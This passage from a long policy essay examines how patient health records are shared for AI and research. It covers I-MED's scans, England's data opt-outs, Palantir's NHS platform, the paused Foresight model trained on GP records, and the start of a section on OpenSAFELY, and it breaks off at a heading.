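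The comparison works better for counts than for whole medical histories, which can remain distinctive after names are removed. Even if the records were perfectly anonymous, a patient may not want to help a particular company build a product. In the Australian screening study, only a third of the people who chose who could use their data gave companies permission. That preference probably does not justify a veto over every research project, but it is a good reason to tell patients how their records are being used.

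Defenders have a stronger argument when they say that consent is impractical, because Epic could not have reached 118 million people. Giving notice is much easier. I-MED was seeing patients every day while it was sharing scans, so it could have put a sign in its waiting rooms and a paragraph on its booking page. Carter and Prictor (2024) point out in *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans* that I-MED's privacy policy did mention sharing data with "research bodies". A patient is unlikely to have guessed that this could include a company partly owned by I-MED.

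Refusal takes more planning because it has to happen before de-identification. Once a hospital has removed the identifiers and sent the file, the recipient cannot tell which record belongs to a patient who objects. The hospital would need to keep a list of refusals and leave those patients out of each transfer. That is routine database work, and it would give patients who object a real choice. InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that I-MED has since begun asking for permission to use scans, but it is asking "providers", which may mean the referring doctors.

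Private gain is the hardest part of the dispute to settle. Annalise.ai's software can read a chest X-ray in seconds, and faster diagnosis could help future patients, including I-MED's own. But Harrison.ai now owns all of Annalise.ai. The investment firm Permira owns I-MED, according to a government briefing released by Australia's medicines and devices regulator (TGA, 2026). Carter and Prictor note that I-MED was reportedly for sale for A$4 billion. Companies need a return to build such products, so profit does not make the project wrong. But it weakens the appeal to a duty to help future patients, because nobody made that help a condition of using the scans, for example by capping the software's price for public hospitals.

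The five questions bring out how little of this the law required anyone to address.

| Question | Chicago and Google | Epic's Cosmos models | I-MED and Annalise.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can patients see the use? | Partly: Google announced the partnership five months after the agreement | Partly: the researchers published a paper, but HIPAA requires no notice | Barely, until the press report of 2024 |
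| Can they refuse it with effect? | The admission form included agreement to research, with no separate choice about Google | HIPAA gives them no right to | No |
| Do they share in the decision? | No: a review board approved the study | Only through health systems, which elect the council | No |
| Can an independent body stop it? | Officials can enforce HIPAA, but the courts turned the patient away | Under HIPAA, only if the de-identification is inadequate | The regulator could still investigate, but chose not to |
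| Do the gains return to them? | Possibly through better care; the form ruled out payment | Possibly, through tools for the hospitals that contribute | Possibly, through better diagnosis; the profits go to the companies |

In both legal systems, almost everything depends on whether the data are still personal. The holder of personal data has to follow rules on purpose, notice and permission, but none of these apply once the data are no longer personal, even those that would be easy to keep. A legislature could treat the rules separately, for instance by letting hospitals share de-identified records without consent but requiring them to list each recipient in a public register.

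### Recent American laws

*Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) describes recent laws in California and Texas on telling patients about AI in their care. California requires a disclosure with certain messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. The Texas law applies more broadly, whenever a provider uses AI in connection with a patient's treatment. A Texan may therefore learn that software helped read her scan, but the law does not entitle her to know whether her earlier scans were used to train it.

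Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' health data to China, Russia and several other countries for national security reasons, even if the data are de-identified. The rule does not affect American developers who buy the same records for use in the United States.

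## Opting out in England: care.data, the 2021 GP data programme and the Palantir platform

Unlike the patients in Epic's database or I-MED's clinics, people in England can keep their identifiable records out of most research and planning, without giving a reason or affecting their care. According to the House of Lords Library (2026), 5.69% of patients, roughly 3.5 million people, had opted out as of July 2026. People can opt out without having to understand a consent form, and if enough of them do, they might also put pressure on the institutions that hold the data. Three national programmes have tested whether opt-outs have this effect.

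### care.data

General practitioners (GPs), England's family doctors, hold the fullest record of most people's health. In 2013 NHS England, which runs the health service, planned a programme called care.data that would copy coded information from every GP practice to a central database and link it to hospital records. Health service planners and researchers would use the linked data, and companies could apply for access.

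The Health and Social Care Act 2012 allowed the central body to require the data from GPs, so the programme did not depend on patients' consent. NHS England let patients object, and in January 2014 it sent households a leaflet called *Better information means better care*. The leaflet did not mention care.data by name or include an opt-out form, and patients who wanted to object had to contact their GP practice. In a BBC poll the next month, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving the leaflet.

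NHS England halted care.data in 2014, and the government scrapped it in 2016. The government's project inspectors had given it their worst rating, partly because patients had been told so little, according to *General Practice Data for Planning and Research*, a paper by Freeguard and Shepley for the Institute for Government, a London think tank.

In their 2015 paper on care.data's missing social licence, Pam Carter, Graeme Laurie and Mary Dixon-Woods found three faults in the programme. The public had poor grounds for trusting it. It disrupted patients' expectation that GPs would keep their information confidential, because GPs would now have to pass it on. And people could not tell whether care.data was a public good or would mainly serve companies. But this explanation came after the event, and a social licence is hard to observe until a programme loses it, so almost any failure can be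 put down to not having one. The next attempt to collect GP records was a better test, because by then officials could have learned from the first.

### How the national data opt-out works

Since May 2018, patients have been able to register a national data opt-out online or by phone. NHS bodies must then leave them out when they release confidential patient information for purposes beyond the patients' own care. The opt-out does not cover:

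- the patient's own care, including the administration it requires
- anonymised data
- disclosures that the law requires, for instance under a court order
- the control of infectious diseases and other serious risks to public health
- studies that the patient has separately agreed to join

The exemption for anonymised data is narrower than it looks. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) note in *NHS national data opt-outs* that the opt-out applies to most planning and research, including work on tightly regulated de-identified data sets.

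The older type 1 opt-out, which patients lodge with their GP practice, stops their identifiable records from leaving the practice for anything except care. If a patient has registered only the national opt-out, her GP record may still be copied into a central database, whose operator must then leave her out of later releases. Few patients are likely to know that they need both.

Neither opt-out lets patients choose which organisations can use their data. In the surveys described earlier, people were far more willing to share data with universities than with companies, but an English patient who objects to a company using their data has to refuse universities as well.

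Refusals also have to reach the people who release the data. In July 2018 the health minister Jackie Doyle-Price told Parliament that a software supplier's coding error had kept about 150,000 patients' objections from being passed on. Some of those patients had objected three years earlier.

### The 2021 GP data programme

On 12 May 2021, NHS Digital, which then ran the national health data systems, announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research. The programme would collect pseudonymised copies of coded GP records from across England. Patients had until 23 June to opt out, which gave them six weeks during a pandemic.

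The NHS did not write to patients. In 2022 the Institute for Government brought together officials, researchers, campaigners and companies to discuss what had gone wrong. Freeguard and Shepley report that one participant called letters to patients "the only thing that's ever worked". Another said that the short notice made the NHS seem to be trying to sneak something out under cover of the pandemic. GPs were less supportive than officials might have expected, and handling the opt-outs added to their workload. Journalists and campaigners supplied most of the information that reached the public, and some of the headlines were wrong.

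Tazare and colleagues counted 1,339,862 new national opt-outs in June 2021 alone. The table shows their 2021 figures alongside the latest figure from the House of Lords Library.

| Date | Patients opted out | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | NHS Digital had announced the programme |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | The first deadline had just passed |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% | The NHS had paused the programme |
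| July 2026 | 5.69% | Patients were opting out over Palantir |

The NHS postponed the programme's start to September and then, in July, paused it without setting a new date. Ministers promised that patients could opt out at any time and have their collected data deleted. The NHS also committed to analysing GP data only inside a secure data environment, which campaigners had long demanded.

The programme never recovered. The government is now pursuing much the same aim through the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give approved researchers secure access to linked GP, hospital and prescription data. The government expects to launch the first parts of the service by the end of 2026. A separate collection of GP data, set up for the pandemic, continued, and researchers later trained an AI model on it. Another group proposed a trust through which patients could govern GP data together.

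All three faults that Carter and colleagues had found in care.data recurred in 2021, which makes their account more convincing. The effect of the opt-outs themselves is harder to judge, because campaigners had also threatened legal action and the NHS could hardly run the programme without GPs. But a research database becomes less useful as people leave it, and a million people had opted out in a month, which gave officials a reason to expect more. Freeguard and Shepley cite research by Wellcome, a health research charity, suggesting that concern about commercial use could raise the opt-out rate to 25%.

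Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether this was a success. One saw the opt-outs as a "really strong signal" from people who were uncomfortable. Another feared that political parties could have exploited the issue and destroyed the value of the data. Both may be right, because the opt-outs could put pressure on the NHS only by threatening to make the data less useful.

### What uneven opt-outs do to the data

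Opt-out rates varied by sex, age and area. Tazare and colleagues found that by the end of June 2021, 5.53% of women had opted out compared with 4.41% of men, and 6.37% of people in their thirties compared with 1.38% of children under ten. Across local health areas, the rate ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Opt-out rates showed no clear relationship with deprivation.

The simplest problem with opt-outs is that they shrink the sample. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of ten million adults designed to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With everyone's records, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%. At England's current opt-out rate, this loss is small for most studies, but it matters more for rare diseases and small groups.

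Bias is a more serious problem because a larger sample does not remove it. Tazare and colleagues illustrate this with anxiety and a rare cancer. Suppose that among ten million people, 10% have anxiety and 1% have the cancer, and the two conditions are unrelated. Suppose also that 15% of people with anxiety but not the cancer opt out, compared with 5% of everyone else.

1. Of the 10,000 people with both conditions, 9,500 remain in the data.
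2. Of the 990,000 people with anxiety but no cancer, 841,500 remain.
3. Among the anxious people who remain, the cancer rate is 9,500 out of 851,000, or 1.12%.
4. Among people without anxiety, equal shares of the sick and the healthy have left, so the rate is still 1%.

Anxiety now seems to raise the risk of cancer by about 12%, although only 6% of the population has opted out. Doctors might worry anxious patients needlessly, and a model trained on the data would learn the same false pattern. Researchers could correct for it if they knew who had left, but an opt-out removes that information. For the same reason, Tazare and colleagues could show that this bias is possible at current opt-out rates, but could not measure how much it affects real studies.

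Letting people opt out distorts the data, but asking them to opt in would probably distort it more, because people who ignore a letter would then be left out instead of included. The NHS can also reduce the distortion by not giving people reasons to opt out.

### The Federated Data Platform

In 2023, NHS England awarded the American software company Palantir a £330 million contract to build the Federated Data Platform. The software connects records that hospitals and regional health bodies hold in separate systems, so staff can manage waiting lists, plan discharges and see where beds are free. Palantir is best known for its work with intelligence agencies, armies and the American immigration authorities, and was a controversial choice from the start. Before the award, the National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, acknowledged the public's concerns in *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023) and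 pointed to earlier failures, including the 2021 programme.

Under the contract, Palantir is a data processor for NHS England and the hospitals, so it cannot train AI models for its own purposes. The NHS can still have AI tools built on the platform for its own use. Palantir routinely tells critics that its customers control their data and that it neither sells nor mines that data.

This protects patients against the company, but not against harmful instructions from its customer. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), an opinion piece by a trainee GP, cites a report in *The Observer* that Louis Mosley, Palantir's UK head, said the company would comply if a future government had a "clear public mandate" to share health data for mass deportation. Ali adds that American law can compel Palantir, like other US companies, to hand over data stored in Britain.

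Ali also questions whether the limits on GP data have been followed. NHS England said that GP records would stay off the national platform and enter local versions only if practices agreed. According to Medact, a health campaign charity that Ali cites, analysts in some regions say they were told to load GP data without practices' explicit consent.

#### The July 2026 admission

NHS England had to publish an assessment of the platform's privacy risks, one of the few places where the public could check who sees the records. In July 2026, after a request from the National Data Guardian, it admitted that the assessment was wrong. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, reports that the document had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data in part of the platform. NHS England said it was correcting the error and added, "we apologise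 for any confusion this has caused". The National Data Guardian could not verify that the access was necessary, and warned that trust erodes quickly when such access surprises people.

The admission weakens the case for transparency as a substitute for consent, because a patient who read the official assessment carefully would have formed a false belief and could not have discovered the mistake herself. It does not prove that anyone misused data, since a processor's staff may lawfully see identifiable records if the controller has instructed them to and the work requires it.

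#### Opting out over Palantir

James Frith, the minister for health innovation, wrote to the chair of the Commons health committee about opt-outs in a letter dated 21 August and published on 2 September 2026. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data. In the letter, Frith reported about 20,000 extra opt-outs when the platform was announced in 2023 and about 60,000 more in the four months before he wrote. He attributed the recent rise to media interest rather than anything the programme had done.

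The rise is about 0.1% of the population, and people were opting out roughly ninety times more slowly than in June 2021. Frith compared the rise with the 2021 surge, which took the rate from below 1% to above 5%, according to the letter. The "below 1%" figure appears to be wrong, since the rate before the surge was 2.77% in the NHS data that Tazare and colleagues used. The number of opt-outs also cannot show why each person opted out.

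The opt-out does little to keep these people's records off the platform. It does not cover care, which includes managing waiting lists and hospital discharges, or planning with anonymised data. Their records still pass through Palantir's software but are withheld from research that may have nothing to do with Palantir. Patients who want to object to the platform itself have to use their right to object under the GDPR. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform* that 44,000 people had done so by the end of September. NHS England said it would respond, but a data controller can refuse such an objection if it has compelling grounds.

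#### Disputed benefits and the end of the contract

The argument for accepting the platform is that it helps patients. Ministers and Palantir have claimed that it enabled more than 100,000 extra operations. The legal campaign group Foxglove's *Email your MP about Palantir's NHS contract* points out that many hospitals using the tool did fewer operations than before, and quotes NHS England's concession that it "cannot therefore draw conclusions about cause and effect". The evidence on discharges is also contested. One study found that the platform's discharge tool brought no improvement, while Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims*, reports that, according to NHS figures, it cut delays by up to 28%. That figure is the best result, and hospitals that adopt a tool early may have been improving anyway. NHS England has commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College London,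 but the final report is not due until 2029.

By then the contract will be ending. On 16 November 2026 the government announced that the contract would run until March 2029, with a new tender from late 2027, according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026). Good Law Project celebrated the decision in *WIN* (2026), which quotes Frith's aim of ending "over-dependence" on one supplier. Other campaigners were less pleased, because the government could have used a break clause to start removing Palantir in February 2027. David Nicholl of the Doctors' Association UK called the decision "a missed opportunity" in the association's *Palantir* (2026), and Hegarty stressed in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (2026) that it keeps the company in place for two more years.

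Williamson (2026), in *Palantir Targets MPs With 'Intimidating' Letters*, reports that Palantir's Mosley wrote to two MPs in June, listing their criticisms of the company in Parliament and offering to meet. One of them, Jeremy Corbyn, called the letters an attempt to intimidate. It is also ordinary for a company to offer to meet its critics, but patients, who have made 44,000 objections, have not received such an offer.

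### The single patient record and control of GP data

The next dispute, over a single patient record, is already under way. The government's Health Bill, introduced in May 2026, would create the record to bring together everyone's health and social care information for patients and the staff who treat them. According to the government's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), patients should see a core set of their data in the NHS App from 2028, and the full record should cover all of England by 2030. The Bill reached the House of Lords in the autumn and was still before Parliament on 1 December, when PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) called for patients' rights to be written into the Bill.

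The clinical case is strong. The fact sheet cites a review of 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the following year, which found that poor information sharing was a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. The doubts are about secondary use. The Bill creates no new legal route to the records for research or planning but keeps the existing ones, so anyone who can lawfully obtain health data today could apply for a far more complete record. This could make the record attractive for training AI, and that use could go ahead without another vote in Parliament.

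The Bill would also change who decides whether to share GP records. Each GP practice is currently the controller of its patients' records and can decide whether to share them for purposes the law does not require. Under the Bill, ministers could make regulations that compel practices to share data with the single record. Hill Dickinson's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that these regulations could also impose fines and set aside the duty of confidentiality, although both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them. In *Medical Records* (2026), a written answer from June, the health minister Baroness Merron said that the government had made no final decision on controllership. Its starting position is that practices remain controllers of the data they hold, while the operator of the single record becomes a controller of any data whose use it decides.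 Practices could then still be controllers but be unable to refuse to share data.

Bevan Brittan, another law firm, quotes Mark Coley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, arguing that GPs should be the controllers of the single record so that they can speak for their patients. The argument has some force, since GPs' reluctance helped to stop the 2021 programme. But patients do not elect GPs either, and thousands of separate controllers can slow down useful research as easily as harmful projects. According to HTN's *Health Bill in House of Commons draws questions on data privacy* (2026), the Health Secretary, James Murray, offered MPs a different safeguard, saying that the data would stay in their existing systems, with an audit trail of who had looked at them. The audit trail would help patients most if they could read it themselves.

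The opt-out may change at the same time. Understanding Patient Data (2026), an initiative that explains health data policy, notes that it is under review. The opt-out is a weak check on ministers because it rests on government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so they can rewrite it. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposes an amendment to put it into law and extend it to the single record. The group also accuses officials of weakening the opt-out.

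### Leaving without bargaining

The opt-out deals well with only one of the five questions. Patients can refuse most research uses of their identifiable records and still receive any treatment that other people's data help to develop. But a refusal, like a withdrawal of consent, can come too late for models already trained. The opt-out does not help patients see how their data are used. In 2014 and 2021 they learned most of what they knew from the press, and in 2026 the official account of the platform was wrong. The opt-out also gives patients no say in the decision and no share of the gains, and it does not create an independent body that can stop a project. The National Data Guardian obtained a correction and an apology from NHS England but can only advise. The ICO can enforce data protection law but cannot judge whether Palantir was a wise choice.

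In 2021, a million people opting out of the GP data programme contributed to a pause and to better security, which no patient could have obtained alone. But the conditions were unusual, because people had a deadline, campaigners told them about it, and the programme needed the data they were withholding. The Palantir platform does not depend in this way on the data that opt-outs withhold, and ministers can treat 60,000 opt-outs as a problem for research.

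Even when a mass opt-out succeeds, the NHS has nobody to negotiate with. The 1.3 million people who opted out in June 2021 had no representative who could accept its new promises on their behalf, and the opt-out rate has risen slowly since, so few of them can have opted back in. GP leaders now speak for patients, and told Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, that they would keep reminding them of the opt-out until the government gave clear assurances about the single record. This pressure may win patients better terms, but the doctors choose what to ask for, and a patient who wants to support cancer research while keeping her records away from a particular company still cannot register that choice.

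## Foresight: a model trained on the records of 57 million people

The pandemic collection of GP records, which the NHS set up in 2020 for work on COVID-19 only, continued after the 2021 programme failed. In May 2025, researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London announced that they were training an AI model called Foresight on NHS data from across England. Doctors' organisations objected that they had not known the data included the pandemic GP records. NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025, and it has not resumed.

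Foresight avoided two common objections to such projects. No company owned the model or saw the records, and everything stayed on a computer system that the NHS controls. The dispute is mainly about whether the right people approved the training and whether it counted as COVID-19 research.

### How the model works

*Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version, trained on records from two London hospital trusts and an American intensive care database. Much of that material was doctors' free text, so software first had to find the medical concepts in the notes. The national version used records that were already coded. Its training works like this:

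1. The team puts a patient's coded events in order, for example a diagnosis of diabetes, a prescription for metformin, a COVID-19 vaccination and an admission for a heart attack.
2. Each kind of event has its own token, a number that stands for it. The model's vocabulary contains about 40,000 tokens.
3. The network receives the first part of the history and gives every token a probability of coming next.
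4. The software compares this forecast with the event that actually followed, and slightly adjusts the network so that the real event would have scored higher.
5. It repeats this for billions of events.

Such a model looks further ahead by adding a predicted event to the history and predicting again, as Epic's Comet does. In the research poster *Foresight-SDE*, Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues list three uses: forecasting demand for services, finding patients at high risk and imitating clinical trials. Imitating trials would mean estimating what would have happened to patients on a different drug. This is the hardest use because doctors choose drugs partly according to how ill someone is, so the model's estimate of a drug's effect can include the effect of the illness.

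### 57 million people or 51 million

The project's own documents give different figures for its size. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives 57 million people and over 10 billion events, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. The poster gives 51 million people and 13 billion events. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides about the project, also gives 57 million people but lists only about 8 billion events, from eight data sets.

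None of these documents explains the difference. The launch announcement from NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre that worked on the earlier version, gives 57 million as the number of people living in England, so that figure probably counts everyone whose records the team could use. The lower figure may be the number left for training after the team held back some people's records to test the model. Holding back a tenth would leave 51.3 million.

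That guess cannot fully explain the gap, because the smaller group has more events, about 255 per person on the poster compared with 140 in the slides. The team must also have changed which events it counted, or drawn its data at different times. The gap makes little difference to the ethics, but a patient could not tell from the published figures whether her record was used for training.

### Safeguards and the status of the data

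The team worked inside NHS England's secure data environment. Codes replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the records or the model. The model had to stay inside the environment. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that results could leave only after a member of NHS staff had checked that they would not identify anyone.

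Because the model stayed inside, the team did not yet have to show that nobody could extract patients' details from it. ZME Science quotes Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, who called private generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted these models to stay under strict NHS control. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, the software engineer Junade Ali was more enthusiastic and expected "large-scale advances in improving human health."

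The safeguards would have become harder to maintain as the project grew. NHS England called the data "broad but shallow" and said the team hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. Notes can contain names and family details that remain in the text when patients' identifiers are replaced with codes.

Officials and campaigners also disagreed about the legal status of the records. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called them "anonymised" in the launch announcement. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the privacy campaign group's complaint to the ICO, argued that only the direct identifiers had been removed. It gave the example of a woman with three children. The dates she gave birth are almost certainly unique, and anyone who recognises them can read everything else linked to her code.

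The group has the stronger argument. Its example works the same way as the search for the neighbour by her hospital dates, and the ICO's guidance, which the complaint quotes, treats pseudonymised data as personal data. NHS England's register has described many such releases as anonymised under a code that the ICO wrote for the 1998 Act. Even under *EDPS v SRB*, which does not bind British courts, the records would have remained personal data for NHS England, which did the coding itself. medConfidential writes in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that the health department, the ICO and the researchers now all agree with it.

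If the records were personal data, the project could still be lawful without consent, but someone had to tell patients about the use, and it had to be compatible with the purpose for which the NHS had collected the data.

### An approval from 2020

In 2020 NHS Digital, which later merged into NHS England, signed a data sharing agreement with a group of universities that wanted to study COVID-19 and heart disease. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), led the programme. The programme later widened to other health conditions and their links with COVID-19. By 2025 the agreement named 16 universities as data controllers, including UCL and King's.

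Advisory groups reviewed the umbrella agreement as a whole, and a board run by the consortium then approved individual projects. According to *NHS* (Merron, 2025), a written answer to Parliament, each project also needed the consent of NHS England's representative on the board. The board had to keep a list of projects and report on them every quarter.

Ten days later, on 30 June 2025, Merron gave the Lords that list. Foresight is the only one of its 71 entries whose title mentions AI. The full title, "Foresight: a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", does tie the project to the permitted purpose. Merron confirmed that NHS England's independent advisers had not reviewed any of the individual projects.

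An umbrella arrangement makes sense in an emergency. In 2020 researchers needed to know quickly which heart patients were most at risk, and separate reviews of similar studies would have delayed them. medConfidential accepts this but objects that the consortium was still using the arrangement years later for a project unlike the others. It says Foresight began in 2023, two years after the GP professions had last advised on the agreement.

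### Which checks took place

NHS England promises several checks on the use of its data, including an entry in its data use register. The Advisory Group for Data, made up of independent members and NHS England staff, reviews applications and publishes its minutes. If an application includes GP data, a Profession Advisory Group with members from the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) also reviews it.

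| Check | On the umbrella agreement | On Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| NHS England's data use register | Listed | No entry describing the project, according to medConfidential |
| Advisory Group for Data and its predecessor | At least eight reviews between 2020 and 2022 | None before the launch |
| Profession Advisory Group | Advice in June 2020 and July 2021 | None in the published minutes, according to medConfidential |
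| Consortium board, including NHS England | Decided on projects under the agreement | Approved |
| NHS staff check on results | Required before export | Never reached, because the team had not asked to export any |

The register is the check a patient could have used herself. HDR UK published an entry for Foresight, but on its own website. The entry names several of the data sets and links the project to the government's wish for "UK Sovereign foundation models", meaning home-grown, general-purpose AI. In *Annex 1 Health Data Research UK* (2026), medConfidential complains that this separate list contained less information and ended a decade in which everyone could rely on a single register.

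medConfidential also points out that the register entry for the agreement said "sub-licensing: no", so a reader would not have expected other projects beneath it. The consortium has a plausible reply. UCL and King's were already parties to the agreement, so they may not have needed a sub-licence. Still, a careful reader of the official register would have learned about a programme on heart disease and COVID-19, and nothing about a generative model.

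NHS England also had an opportunity to ask the Advisory Group for Data for advice in February 2024, when it told the group about an amendment to the agreement. According to medConfidential, work on Foresight had already begun by then, and the group's published minutes do not mention the project.

The group heard about Foresight the following year, eight days after the launch, in an update recorded in NHS England's *AGD minutes 15th May 2025* (2025). The minutes describe the use of data for such a project as "novel" and record that NHS England was looking into the data the team had used and the governance of projects under the agreement. Training was already under way by the time NHS England recognised that this was a new kind of use.

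### The doctors' challenge and the pause

The joint IT committee of the BMA and the RCGP asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the BMA told Pulse that it was unclear whether the organisers had followed the correct processes (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). The RCGP (2025) stressed that GPs are themselves data controllers and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

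NHS England agreed to the pause but disputed the criticism. It said that approved researchers had done the work in a secure system and that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement. The group had reviewed the agreement, but this did not answer the doctors' complaint, which was about the AI project.

NHS England's *AGD minutes 5th June 2025* (2025) report that NHS England had paused Foresight while its data protection officer reviewed the data sharing, and had told the consortium to start no new projects under the agreement. Eight projects already awaiting approval would go to the advisory group. NHS England also promised to improve "the approach to, and visibility of, such projects".

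The group considered the eight projects on 12 June. They used the pandemic GP data, so each had to have a genuine COVID-19 purpose. According to the minutes, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the group supported four and declined to support the other four, usually because COVID-19 was not central enough. In its complaint to the ICO, medConfidential overstated this result by writing that the group had not supported "the majority". But support for only half is still a poor result for projects that, by medConfidential's account, HDR UK had already approved.

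Foresight was not among the eight, and the decisions suggest that the group might have either supported or rejected it. The group rejected a simulation of aortic disease because COVID-19 was only an addition to a wider project, and the launch announcement for Foresight similarly included predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses in general. But the group supported a study of stroke and dementia that aimed partly to improve risk prediction, asking only that the researchers concentrate on COVID-19. NHS England's case study lists expansion "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim, which suggests that NHS England thought the existing work was within the limit.

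The controversy also worried the oversight board of OpenSAFELY (2025), a separate system for research on GP records. On 4 June, the board asked NHS England to make clear that OpenSAFELY had nothing to do with Foresight.

### The complaints and the 2026 preprint

The BMA complained to the ICO, and medConfidential submitted its own document on 6 July 2025. The public has learned little about what followed. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record only that the group received a spoken update in a confidential session. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) in its disclosure log.

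The fullest account of the outcome comes from one of the complainants, medConfidential, in *The Adolescent Health Study*, its long 2026 attack on HDR UK. The group writes that HDR UK told the ICO it was not a data controller and that NHS England had made all the decisions. The ICO reportedly accepted this and found that NHS England was the controller, so the basis of the complaint "fell away". According to medConfidential, the ICO also found that the team had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. The group believes that the investigation report is not public.

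If this account is right, the ICO named NHS England as the controller, while the advisory group's minutes listed 16 universities. These statements may not conflict, because several bodies can be controllers together, but a patient who wanted to object would not have known whom to write to.

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint about the model. According to passages medConfidential quotes, they had trained several versions before the pause, at least one on the full training set. They had predicted outcomes directly and indirectly linked to COVID-19 and run a first evaluation, but had not yet asked to export the combined results. The paper concludes that the technology needs transparent governance, continuing public and professional engagement, and rigorous clinical testing.

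medConfidential draws two accusations from the preprint. It first claims that the text shows HDR UK deciding who got access, contrary to what the charity had told the ICO. The evidence is that the paper tells interested researchers to contact an HDR UK address and credits a senior HDR UK figure with having "coordinated approvals". This is weak. Someone can coordinate approvals without making the decisions, and Merron had told Parliament that nothing could proceed without NHS England's representative. HDR UK may have had more influence in practice than that rule suggests, but an email address does not prove it.

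The second accusation is that the launch publicity had no results to support it. NHS England said in its case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", although nobody had checked any results for release. medConfidential argues that the team must produce checked results, admit that the claims were baseless, or admit that it evaded the checks. A more innocent explanation is that the claims of potential were based on the earlier hospital version, but "demonstrates" would still be too strong a word for the national model.

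medConfidential reports that the researchers have not submitted the project for fresh approval, and that HDR UK asked to move its work to a smaller Welsh data environment. Meanwhile the rule at the centre of the dispute has changed. In 2026 a new Direction, a formal instruction to NHS England, allowed reuse of the pandemic GP data for other purposes. A similar project might now have a clearer legal route to the same records. The Direction came too late to settle whether the original training had been within the rules.

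### What patients could see, refuse and gain

Before May 2025, patients could find out about Foresight only if they knew about the consortium and looked at its website. Far more people then learned of it from the publicity than had from any register, but the model was already being trained.

Patients could opt out only in part. Those who had objected at their GP practice were left out of the GP data, but their hospital and vaccination records could still be used. The national data opt-out did not apply, because it exempts work on infectious disease, so all the records of people who had registered only that opt-out could have gone into the training data. medConfidential accepts the exemption for real pandemic research, so the argument over whether Foresight was about COVID-19 was also about whether the team could override these refusals. An objection now would not affect the versions already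 trained.

NHS England says that members of the public helped to approve and shape the research, a bigger role than patients in Chicago or at I-MED's clinics had. NHS England had also promised to seek advice on GP data from the GPs' representatives, but they took no part in approving the project. The advisory groups could not have vetoed it, since they only advise the NHS England official who makes the final decision.

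The gains would have been easier to justify than those of most projects in this field. The NHS would have kept the model, no company would have sold it back to hospitals, and data on nearly the whole population could have improved predictions for rare diseases and minority groups. Nobody has yet received these benefits, and if the model is as useful as its makers believe, the pause harms patients too.

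### Did governance fail or work?

Governance arguably failed because the people whose job was to question the project never reviewed it. Reviewers had approved a programme on heart disease and COVID-19, and the consortium used that approval for a generative model that NHS England later called novel. If reviewers had seen the project early, they might have narrowed it to COVID-19 outcomes or required a plan for testing whether the model had memorised patients' records. They might also have approved it as it stood, which would have protected the researchers from the dispute that followed.

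Governance arguably succeeded here because doctors objected and NHS England stopped the work 22 days after the launch. The Royal Free kept using Streams after the regulator ruled against it, and I-MED's patients learned about the use of their scans years after most of the sharing. The Foresight pause, by contrast, took effect immediately because the records and the model were in one place under NHS control. NHS England also ended the consortium's power to start new projects, and the later reviews showed that the advisory group was willing to say no.

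The first reading explains more of what happened. The doctors acted because of a press release, and a less publicised project could have continued under the same agreement. By the time they acted, the team had already trained the model on the full data set. Eighteen months after the pause began, patients still have no public ruling on whether the training was allowed, and the researchers have neither approval to continue nor a final order to stop.

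The second reading is right that the power came from doctors' control of the records. Ali notes that GP partners are legally responsible for how their practices share data, so NHS England could not easily ignore their representatives. Patients had no comparable power of their own and depended on the doctors' leverage, which the Health Bill could weaken.

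## OpenSAFELY: research on GP records with every analysis made public

Like Foresight, OpenSAFELY uses GP records from across England without asking each patient. The BMA and medConfidential both complained to the ICO about Foresight but support OpenSAFELY, whose oversight board asked NHS England to distance it from Foresight. Researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built OpenSAFELY in 2020 to study COVID-19. Its first published study, on the risk factors for dying of the disease, covered about 17 million adults. The platform keeps researchers away from the records and publishes the analyses they run.

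### How an analysis runs

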